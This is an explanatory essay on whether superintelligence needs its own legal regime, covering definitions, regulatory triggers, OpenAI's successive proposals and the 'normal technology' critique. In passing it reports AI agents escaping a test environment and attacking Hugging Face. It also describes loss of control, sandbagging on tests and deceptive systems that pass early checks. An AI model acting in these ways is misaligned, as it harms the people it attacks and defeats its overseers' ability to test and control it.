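# Should transformative AI and superintelligent AI be regulated differently?

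## What the two categories mean and why the line matters for law

Transformative AI and superintelligence both describe artificial intelligence far more powerful than the systems of the early 2020s. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Both terms began in research on the long-term future of AI and now appear in bills, company policy papers and draft treaties. Lawmakers can write one set of rules for all powerful AI or make superintelligence a separate legal category.

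The case for a separate category starts from the different harms the two kinds of system could cause. An AI system that does most office work could cost millions of people their jobs while still doing exactly what its owners tell it. A system that outthinks its makers might stop obeying them, and some researchers believe this could lead to human extinction. Unemployment insurance would help with the first harm but not the second. But a law can treat the two kinds of system differently only if someone can tell them apart, preferably before either does any damage, and the people who coined the terms did not design them for that purpose.

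### Transformative AI

In 2016 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted a name for the kind of AI it thought most important to prepare for. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, chose "transformative AI" and defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer definition, which a system could satisfy in any of three ways:

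- it can do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive such a transition;
- it can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- it is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The longer definition relies less on effects. Its condition about jobs concerns what a system can do, regardless of what it has done so far, so a tester could in principle check it before the system reached any customers. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

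The word "transformative" causes some of the confusion, because people also apply it to electricity, smartphones and office software. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three degrees. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Changes differ in how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. "Transformative" AI would alter most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would shift measures of human progress, such as output per head, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to the radical degree, and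 *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay on how governments should prepare for such AI, uses his stricter standard.

For a legislator, a definition by effects has two drawbacks. First, effects come late, and nobody can say in advance how far a given system will change society, which is why Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the word "potential" into each of their definitions. Second, effects rarely belong to one product. The same paper finds no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused radical change alone; clusters of technologies did it together. A statute has to attach duties to a particular system and developer, but if a hundred AI products from thirty companies jointly remake the economy, it is hard to say which one was transformative.

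### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

The other family of definitions starts from what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make this measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They take a well-educated adult as the standard and score systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman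 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard itself, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

Superintelligence is a higher level of capability than AGI. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition doesn't specify how the intellect is implemented, so a network of computers could qualify. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they perform worse than a single brain in many fields. His 2014 wording compares superintelligence with "humans" rather than the best human brains. This difference would matter in a statute, because a system could meet the 2014 definition but not the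 1998 one. Bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament have proposed legal definitions of superintelligence.

Lawmakers care about superintelligence mainly because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that such risks have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. One is that regulators cannot learn from an extinction the way they learn from accidents involving aircraft and medicines.

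With AI, the route to such an outcome that worries people most is loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines human oversight, either because someone designed it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended. In the passive form, people stop exercising oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can supervise.

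Passive loss of control does not require superintelligence. Neither does "pandemic AI", a system able to engineer and produce new pathogens, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among dangerous types of AI. So it is only roughly true that transformative AI threatens livelihoods while superintelligence threatens lives. The House of Lords Library also records disagreement over whether superintelligence would pose an existential risk at all.

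### How the categories overlap

LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, from superintelligence, which is defined by its capabilities. One system can therefore be both. Karnofsky thought that any superintelligence would probably count as transformative. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) set the threshold for transformative AI at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, and explicitly included AGI and superintelligence. Asking whether the law should treat the two categories differently makes sense only if "transformative AI" means AI short of superintelligence, which is close to a 2018 definition by Horowitz that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote. AGI is then a borderline case, and advocates of stricter and of lighter rules can each argue that their rules should cover it.

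The two kinds of system could arrive in either order. An AI that excelled at designing experiments and little else could speed up science enough to transform the economy; Karnofsky gives a similar example. But superintelligence could also come first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "recursive AI", which can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input and could lead to superintelligence. A company might get that far inside its own data centres before it had sold anything that disrupted the labour market. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise think that radical change could come without a lesser change to warn of it. A government that plans to wait for economic disruption before tightening the rules is assuming that the disruption will come before superintelligence, which is not guaranteed.

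### Where AI stands in late 2026

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that he did not say Astra was AGI, and calls the model "proto-AGI". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did say that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists disputed that an AGI era had begun.

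The scores behind these claims are high. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives Astra 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar interactive environments. But the article, by an AI engineer, argues that results depend heavily on the harness, the software that assembles a model's prompts and manages its tools and memory. Astra and a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, have nearly identical scores on several benchmarks, but he says their work differs noticeably in practice.

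Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, does not think AGI is here. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he estimated in October 2026 that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has acknowledged that he phrases some of this urgently to make governments pay attention, so the dates warrant some caution. He says AI still lacks continuous learning and memory, among other things, an area where GPT-5 scored zero a year earlier.

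By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, claimed that the model surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Even if Brown is right, the model is well short of superintelligence, which would have to surpass top human intelligence in nearly all domains. Companies have also begun to publish measures of how much AI research their own systems do, and these are probably a better guide than exam scores to how far away superintelligence is.

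More test results may not settle the argument over AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes how the term has moved away from its earlier technical use. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, human psychometrics and the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are provisional. He also warns that if a law takes effect when AGI arrives, whoever controls the definition of AGI can bring the law into force or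 delay it, and this holds even if some of his verdicts are wrong.

### What can trigger a rule, and what the rule then asks for

Every rule needs a trigger, a fact that determines which systems or companies it covers. The simplest to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators have usually set compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Developers know roughly what the figure will be before training starts, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that the capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with it. But compute measures an input to the model. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the level of ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to gradually rises.

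A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. Capability is the closest to what a safety regulator wants to know, but it is also the hardest to measure. The harness around a model can change its results, so the rule has to specify the test conditions as well as the score that triggers it. It also has to allow for sandbagging, in which a system hides what it can do by underperforming on a test.

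Some rules apply only to developers above a certain size, often measured by annual revenue. Size is easy to verify, and a size threshold spares start-ups the paperwork. But size doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is, since a large company can release a harmless model and a small company with a clever method could in principle build a dangerous one. Finally, a rule can be triggered by effects in the world, such as a rise in unemployment or a serious accident. This approach suits taxes and income support, which a government can adjust as the damage appears, but it comes too late for harms that nobody can reverse.

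Once a rule applies, the developer's main duties tend to be reporting and testing. Capability reporting means telling an authority what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. Impact reporting covers what AI does to jobs, prices or markets. For example, a capability report might include the fact that a model found and exploited a flaw in a bank's software during testing, while an impact report might include the fact that the bank laid off a third of its analysts after buying the model. Red-teaming is testing in which experts try to make the system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. They may try to persuade it to help with a bioweapon, or set up a situation in which it could escape supervision and see whether it does.

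Both duties have wide support among people who disagree about much else. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UK to require testing of general-purpose systems before deployment and reporting by their developers. RAND, an American research organisation, has recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting as part of preparing for loss of control. Winter and Bullock also propose reporting rules and government testing, and say that legal definitions should be easier to update than statutory ones usually are. That last suggestion looks sensible because the meaning of AGI has changed so quickly, although it gives power over the definitions to whichever agency updates them.

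### Four answers

Legal proposals for superintelligence fall into four groups. Some would set up separate regimes, with light rules for transformative AI and heavy ones for superintelligence. OpenAI has suggested a lightly regulated tier of this sort. Separate regimes would spare ordinary commercial AI from rules designed for an extreme case. Their weakness is in deciding which regime applies, because a developer has a strong incentive to argue that its newest model still belongs under the light rules, and may be the only party with the evidence.

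A single graduated scale avoids an abrupt change in duties between the two categories. Duties grow step by step with compute or capability, and no step is labeled "superintelligence". This works well if danger also grows step by step. But if danger jumps, for instance because AI systems begin to improve their successors without human help, a developer could complete the paperwork for one step when its next model is already several steps higher.

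Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think that no amount of paperwork would be enough. ControlAI, a nonprofit backed by more than a hundred British parliamentarians, wants to prohibit its development because humans could lose control of it. To be useful, a ban must apply before superintelligence exists, so it has to cover precursors, the resources, skills or research aims that a law treats as steps towards superintelligence. This is awkward because many of those are also steps towards useful transformative AI.

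The remaining position is that the law should have no separate category for superintelligence. Its defenders think AI is a normal technology whose risks depend on how people use it, and that superintelligence is too speculative or ill-defined to legislate about. If they are wrong about that, the law would have a gap where AI systems could do the most harm.

The disagreement depends on two questions of fact: whether superintelligence would be dangerous in a way that lesser systems are not, and whether anyone could recognise it in time. A lawmaker who thinks both are true has good reason to want a separate regime for superintelligence. One who thinks it would be dangerous in this way but that nobody could recognise it in time is likely to favour something closer to a ban.

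### System A and System B

Two hypothetical systems make it easier to see what a given law would do. System A is transformative. Its developer trains it with 3×10^26 operations and sells it to firms, where it does most office work at a professional level, but it cannot do AI research unaided. System B, its successor, is superintelligent. The same developer trains it with the same number of operations but better methods, and at first runs it only inside the company.

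| Trigger | System A | System B before release |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3×10^26 operations | 3×10^26 operations |
| Tested capability | Professional office work | Far beyond the best humans, if someone tests for it |
| Size of the developer | Same company | Same company |
| Effects in the world | Large and visible | Possibly none that outsiders can see |

The example deliberately uses equal compute for both systems. If System B had needed ten times as many operations, a legislator could separate the two by setting a higher threshold, and laws that count operations would look better than they are. At 3×10^26 operations, both systems are above the usual thresholds, so such a law covers both without distinguishing between them. The assumption of equal compute is also plausible. Bostrom's 1998 estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain ranged from 10^14 to 10^17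 operations per second, depending on how efficiently programmers could reproduce what brain tissue does. Those estimates measure the speed of a running system rather than the total computation used in training, but in both cases the intelligence that a given amount of computation yields depends heavily on method.

System B starts inside the company because many rules take effect only when a developer releases a model or puts it on the market. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without public release, could be the most consequential use of a system like B, because the obvious first job for a machine that outperforms a company's best researchers is to build the next machine. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh calls the automation of AI research the core problem and says that a significant share of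 AGI development already happens in secret. If he is right, a law that applies only from release would cover System A from the day it went on sale, but regulators might not learn of System B until after it had designed its own successor.

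## OpenAI's proposal for two kinds of oversight

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published three main texts on how governments should oversee very powerful AI, in May 2023, November 2025 and September 2026. In each, it asked for special oversight of a small group of systems or developers and light treatment of nearly everything else, but it drew the line between them in a different place each time. Its own products would have received light treatment under the 2023 and 2025 proposals, but special oversight under the 2026 proposal.

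### Three versions of the line

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defines superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. For projects heading in that direction, it proposes an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. It also suggests that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly rate of growth in capability.

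Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind. The founders thought the AI of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. On the day of publication, Altman added in a post that such regulation must not constrain AI "below a high capability threshold" (reproduced in CriptoTendencias, 2023). None of the founders specified a value for the threshold, and Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* noted that it was unclear which models the exemption covered.

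OpenAI described two schools of thought in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). One holds that AI is a "normal technology", a view some scholars have developed in detail. On this view, AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt and for conventional policy to work. OpenAI applied this view to AI "at around today's capability levels". It wanted minimal regulatory burdens beyond existing ones for most developers, open-source models and almost all deployments, and it especially opposed a patchwork of rules across fifty states.

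The other school expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything humanity has seen. In that case, OpenAI wanted most of the same policies, but also wanted to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It no longer mentioned an inspectorate. Separately, it asked leading laboratories and governments to keep measuring AI's effects on the world, including on jobs, a form of impact reporting.

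In the third version, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national regulation based on capability (Lehane, 2026). The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) contains most of the detail. Under this proposal, large developers would assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire outside auditors every year and report critical safety incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release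 the model without penalty.

### Why a narrow target might permit strict rules

The argument for two regimes is that ordinary AI and superintelligence pose different risks. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice or a tool leaks customer records, courts and regulators can usually deal with the harm afterwards under existing laws. Licences and audits would prevent little extra harm in such cases. They would also take a lot of a small developer's money and time, and would delay useful products or keep them from the public altogether. Superintelligence could pose an existential risk, and Altman and his co-authors argued that merely reacting to such a risk is not enough. Rules for superintelligence therefore have to apply in advance, even if they are expensive.

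The last step, on feasibility, is the most persuasive. Inspecting an AI developer takes skilled people with access to secret systems, and governments have few such people. In its commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. An agency with 200 inspectors could assign 40 to each, but if it had to cover 2,000 developers, it would have one inspector for every ten. The founders also thought that tracking computing power and electricity could make enforcement workable, because the largest projects use so much of both. They warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the systems they were worried about.

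This argument supports applying the strictest rules narrowly, but it doesn't justify exempting any particular system permanently, because it depends on a claim about what systems below the line can do, and that claim can become false. The claim can also be false from the start for a particular danger, such as bioterrorism. In 2025 OpenAI discussed bioterrorism mainly under the superintelligence school, yet a model that is mediocre at most other work could still help someone make a pathogen. The June blueprint corrects this by including biological weapons among the severe risks that leading developers would have to assess now.

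### When "today's" level moves

In November 2025 OpenAI reported that AI could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour. Ten months later Lehane wrote that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since they describe different kinds of work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

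Even so, the change was large. Within that period OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. In July a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

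If Congress had enacted the 2025 exemption in OpenAI's words, a court would have had to decide what "today's capability levels" meant. If the phrase referred to the date of the law, every leading model would have outgrown the exemption within a year, and smaller companies' models would have followed as the technology got cheaper. The law would then no longer have had a narrow target. If the phrase referred to whatever was current, Astra would have been exempt on the day of its release. Under that reading, the law would never apply to any system, except perhaps one that jumped far ahead of all the others.

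The 2026 version avoids both results by following the frontier as it moves. There will always be only a few leading laboratories, so inspectors can keep up. But a developer's position relative to its rivals is a poor measure of what its model can do. If a small company released an open model as capable as Astra in 2028, when the leaders were far ahead, it could claim to be "nowhere near the frontier" and have no obligations, even though its model could break into the same computers. Lehane expects something like this, writing that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available.

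Lehane answers partly that defenders can use the interval to secure critical systems before attackers have equally good tools. This seems reasonable for software, which companies can patch in advance. It is less reassuring for biology, but there he supports a California bill requiring gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, and that bill doesn't depend on classifying models. He also wants obligations proportionate to capabilities and risks. That would require some fixed thresholds, so that any model able to help build a bioweapon triggers certain duties, regardless of who made it or how far ahead the leading models are. The inspections that need the most staff could still apply only to the most advanced models at any given time.

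### Two regimes or one scale

The September 2026 version largely replaces the separate regimes for today's AI and superintelligence with a single scale that has an exempt group at the bottom. In Lehane's account, the leading laboratories already have duties for their current models, those duties grow with capability, and at some point development should slow or stop. Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement comes closest to being a separate category. Lehane says that it isn't happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

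In November, OpenAI's leaders again proposed a separate rule for superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published a broader version with two principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would also accept a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. This limit could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

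The first of these principles is a graduated scale. The second, a cap specific to superintelligence, has a separate justification. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares human aims completely. If so, passing every safety test would not be enough to justify increasing a system's capability without limit.

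To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". It suits a graduated scale because it gives every model a number. It suits a limit "relative to people" less well, because a model's score doesn't show how it compares with a person at running a company or designing a virus. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules.

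On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a more detailed outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. OpenAI's June blueprint expressly withholds the power to block unsafe models from CAISI.

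### If typical regulation could do little

In 2025 OpenAI said that if society cannot adapt to superintelligence in the normal way, we shouldn't expect "typical regulation" to do much either. This is partly right, because a legislature that needs two years to pass a statute may regulate a system several generations out of date. But many rules apply before a technology exists or spreads. A requirement to pass an inspection before a large training run doesn't depend on how quickly people can adapt to the result. OpenAI's founders had asked for inspections, audits and tests for superintelligent systems in 2023.

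The cooperation with the executive branch that OpenAI offered instead also depends on ordinary law. An agency generally needs legal authority to enter a laboratory, demand a test or fine a company. Without that authority, cooperation lasts only as long as both the company and the government of the day want it. OpenAI is more realistic about this in its June 2026 blueprint, where it asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it clear statutory powers, funding and access to classified computing facilities.

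The pessimistic claim could also lead to a more drastic conclusion than OpenAI drew. If regulation cannot manage superintelligence after it arrives, it should restrict what companies may build before then. Supporters of a ban reason in much the same way. In 2023 OpenAI's founders rejected trying to stop superintelligence because that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. By November 2026 Altman and Brockman had written that they would rather never build it than lose human control over the future.

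OpenAI's view of what regulation can do has changed since 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Lehane still writes that laws alone won't make advanced AI safe, but he uses this to argue for supplementing legislation with better monitoring inside laboratories. This claim is much weaker than the 2025 one and easier to defend.

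### Whose interests the exemption serves

The light tier OpenAI described in 2025 covered almost everything the company sold. Ten days before describing it, OpenAI sent the White House's science and technology office a letter in which Lehane (2025) suggested protecting companies that voluntarily partnered with CAISI from state rules on the safety and security of frontier models. Exempting ordinary AI may be good policy, but OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to favour it.

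Critics have made this charge repeatedly. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* accuses the company of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect its own position, and recalls that Altman threatened to stop operating in the EU if OpenAI could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote that OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy was, on one reading, "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought OpenAI should put the industry's lobbying money behind such ideas if it meant them.

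Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute has questioned whether OpenAI's newer support for strong standards fits its record, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill whose requirements included catastrophic risk assessments and shutdown capabilities.

Lehane replies that a public framework should reduce the concentration of power. The leading laboratories now largely set their own safety rules, and he wants to replace this with democratically accountable standards and independent checks. He would exempt small developers and keep frontier rules from becoming rules about open models, so that regulation doesn't entrench the incumbents. He also says a jump in capabilities has led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed. In September the company backed parts of the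 FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work.

The reply is fairly convincing for the 2026 version, which would place burdens on OpenAI that most of its smaller competitors would not carry. The charge fits the 2025 version better. But the June blueprint would still have Congress override state laws that cover the same frontier risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology finds that the federal replacement relies on tests, definitions and certified assessors that do not exist yet. If Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was ready, developers could spend years without working rules from either. OpenAI would benefit from that gap whether or not it intended one. These concerns do not refute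 the case for a narrow target, but they are a good reason not to let the company decide where the line goes or which side of it a model is on.

### Systems A and B under each version

System A, which is on sale, and System B, its superintelligent successor still inside the company, come out differently under the three versions.

| Version | System A | System B before release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Exempt if the threshold is superhuman capability; possibly covered if it is compute | Covered by international inspection if the authority detects it |
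| 2025 | Conventional policy, with reporting on its effects | Cooperation with governments, without specified legal duties |
| 2026 | Risk assessment, evaluation before release, audits and incident reports | Periodic outside assessment, but no evaluation until release |

The choice of threshold matters most in the 2023 version. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would subject both systems to inspection and shrink the exemption for commercial AI. A capability threshold could separate the two systems, but only if someone tested B while it was still secret. The founders' rule does cover any "effort" above the threshold, so inspectors could examine B before it was on the market.

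The 2025 version describes only the two extremes, and System A is between them: well beyond the AI of November 2025 but not superintelligent. OpenAI probably intended conventional policy to apply to it. For System B, OpenAI wrote that no one should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to robustly align and control it. It didn't say who would verify this, or whether a company's use of the system for its own research counts as deployment.

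Under the 2026 version, CAISI would examine System A before it went on sale for severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The listed risks don't include its effect on office jobs. System B would not trigger the release evaluation, but OpenAI's blueprint provides for periodic assessments by certified outsiders. Priority would go to highly capable internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The blueprint doesn't say how often the assessments would take place. If they were annual, System B could be built and design its successor between assessments.

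Incident reporting would not reliably fill that gap. The blueprint's incident reports concern deployed models. Lehane also wants companies to notify affected organisations promptly when, during development or evaluation, a model gets past their security without permission and materially accesses, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential data. System B would not trigger this notice if it only did research inside the company.

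Some of OpenAI's 2026 proposals could stop System B from being built. Lehane and Pachocki both want to require developers to meet shared safety standards or slow down, and the limits proposed in November would add measurable thresholds. Under the 30 November version, B's developer would have to halt at a threshold until it could show adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. Perplexity might distinguish B from A despite their equal compute, because better training methods often produce better predictions. But if B's advantage came mainly from later training in reasoning, its perplexity might be close to A's, and the other evaluations would have to detect the difference. Because Altman and Brockman named nobody to check the scores, the regulator would have to rely on what the developer reported.

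## The case against a superintelligence category: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think superintelligence is incoherent as people usually describe it, while OpenAI's plans assume it can exist. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic new laws. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "normal technology" only for the lighter of its two tiers of rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to far more advanced systems, so they see no need for a second tier.

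### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and from adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. A new method can appear suddenly, but its effects on the economy come only after applications and adoption, which have their own limits on how fast they can happen.

Applications of AI develop slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better cars could drive in more conditions and collect more data, but this took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.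 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing.

Adoption takes time even when the technology works. Electricity had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. The essay also cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about present use, but it does show that many people can try a tool without depending on it.

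Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. *At a glance*, an index of their writing, sums up a follow-up essay with the words "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts." If they are right, the moment a model passes some threshold of intelligence is a poor time to bring a law into force, because little changes at that point.

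### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence alone does not bring it. Humans have changed little biologically since ancient times, yet they can now alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. If intelligence alone did bring such power, a superintelligent system could be dangerous even before any firm adopted it.

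"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people, and expects few real-world tasks in which a machine would far outdo them. It therefore predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In its view, a fair test of persuasion would require listeners to give up something that matters to them. The paper gives little weight to experiments with small charitable donations, since people often donate voluntarily.

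If capability and power are separate, people can limit the power of even a very capable system. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and want to limit the power that people give to AI. Engineers already have tools for this. "Least privilege" gives a program only the access its task needs, so an AI agent that pays invoices cannot open personnel files. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it exceeds a safety limit. Auditors can check a system before use and at intervals afterwards.

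"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, with regulation filling the gaps. Its example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. The paper acknowledges that social media went differently, because harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. It leaves out military AI, a large omission because armed forces may have strong reasons to hand power to machines.

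The argument is strongest where someone has to grant an AI system its power. A bank is unlikely to let an untested system move money, and a system that takes instructions absurdly literally will probably fail long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. The argument is weaker where a system can gain power without anyone granting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which can improve. Deception is harder for their argument to address, because a deceptive system might behave well in every early test and badly later. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. This helps, but how much depends on how well developers understand what they find.

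### The harm that mistaken rules would do

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy should likewise aim to reduce uncertainty. They want governments to fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require more transparency from developers and collect reports of failures. They reject basing policy on the harm of extinction multiplied by its probability, because forecasters' estimates of that probability often differ by orders of magnitude and aren't based on a record of similar events.

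While the future of AI remains uncertain, "AI as Normal Technology" favors policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Strict rules for superintelligence fail this test. Suppose a government fears losing control of superintelligence and licenses only five companies to build powerful models. If the fear was groundless, the government has given five companies control of an essential technology for no benefit. Banks and hospitals would rely on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the five companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

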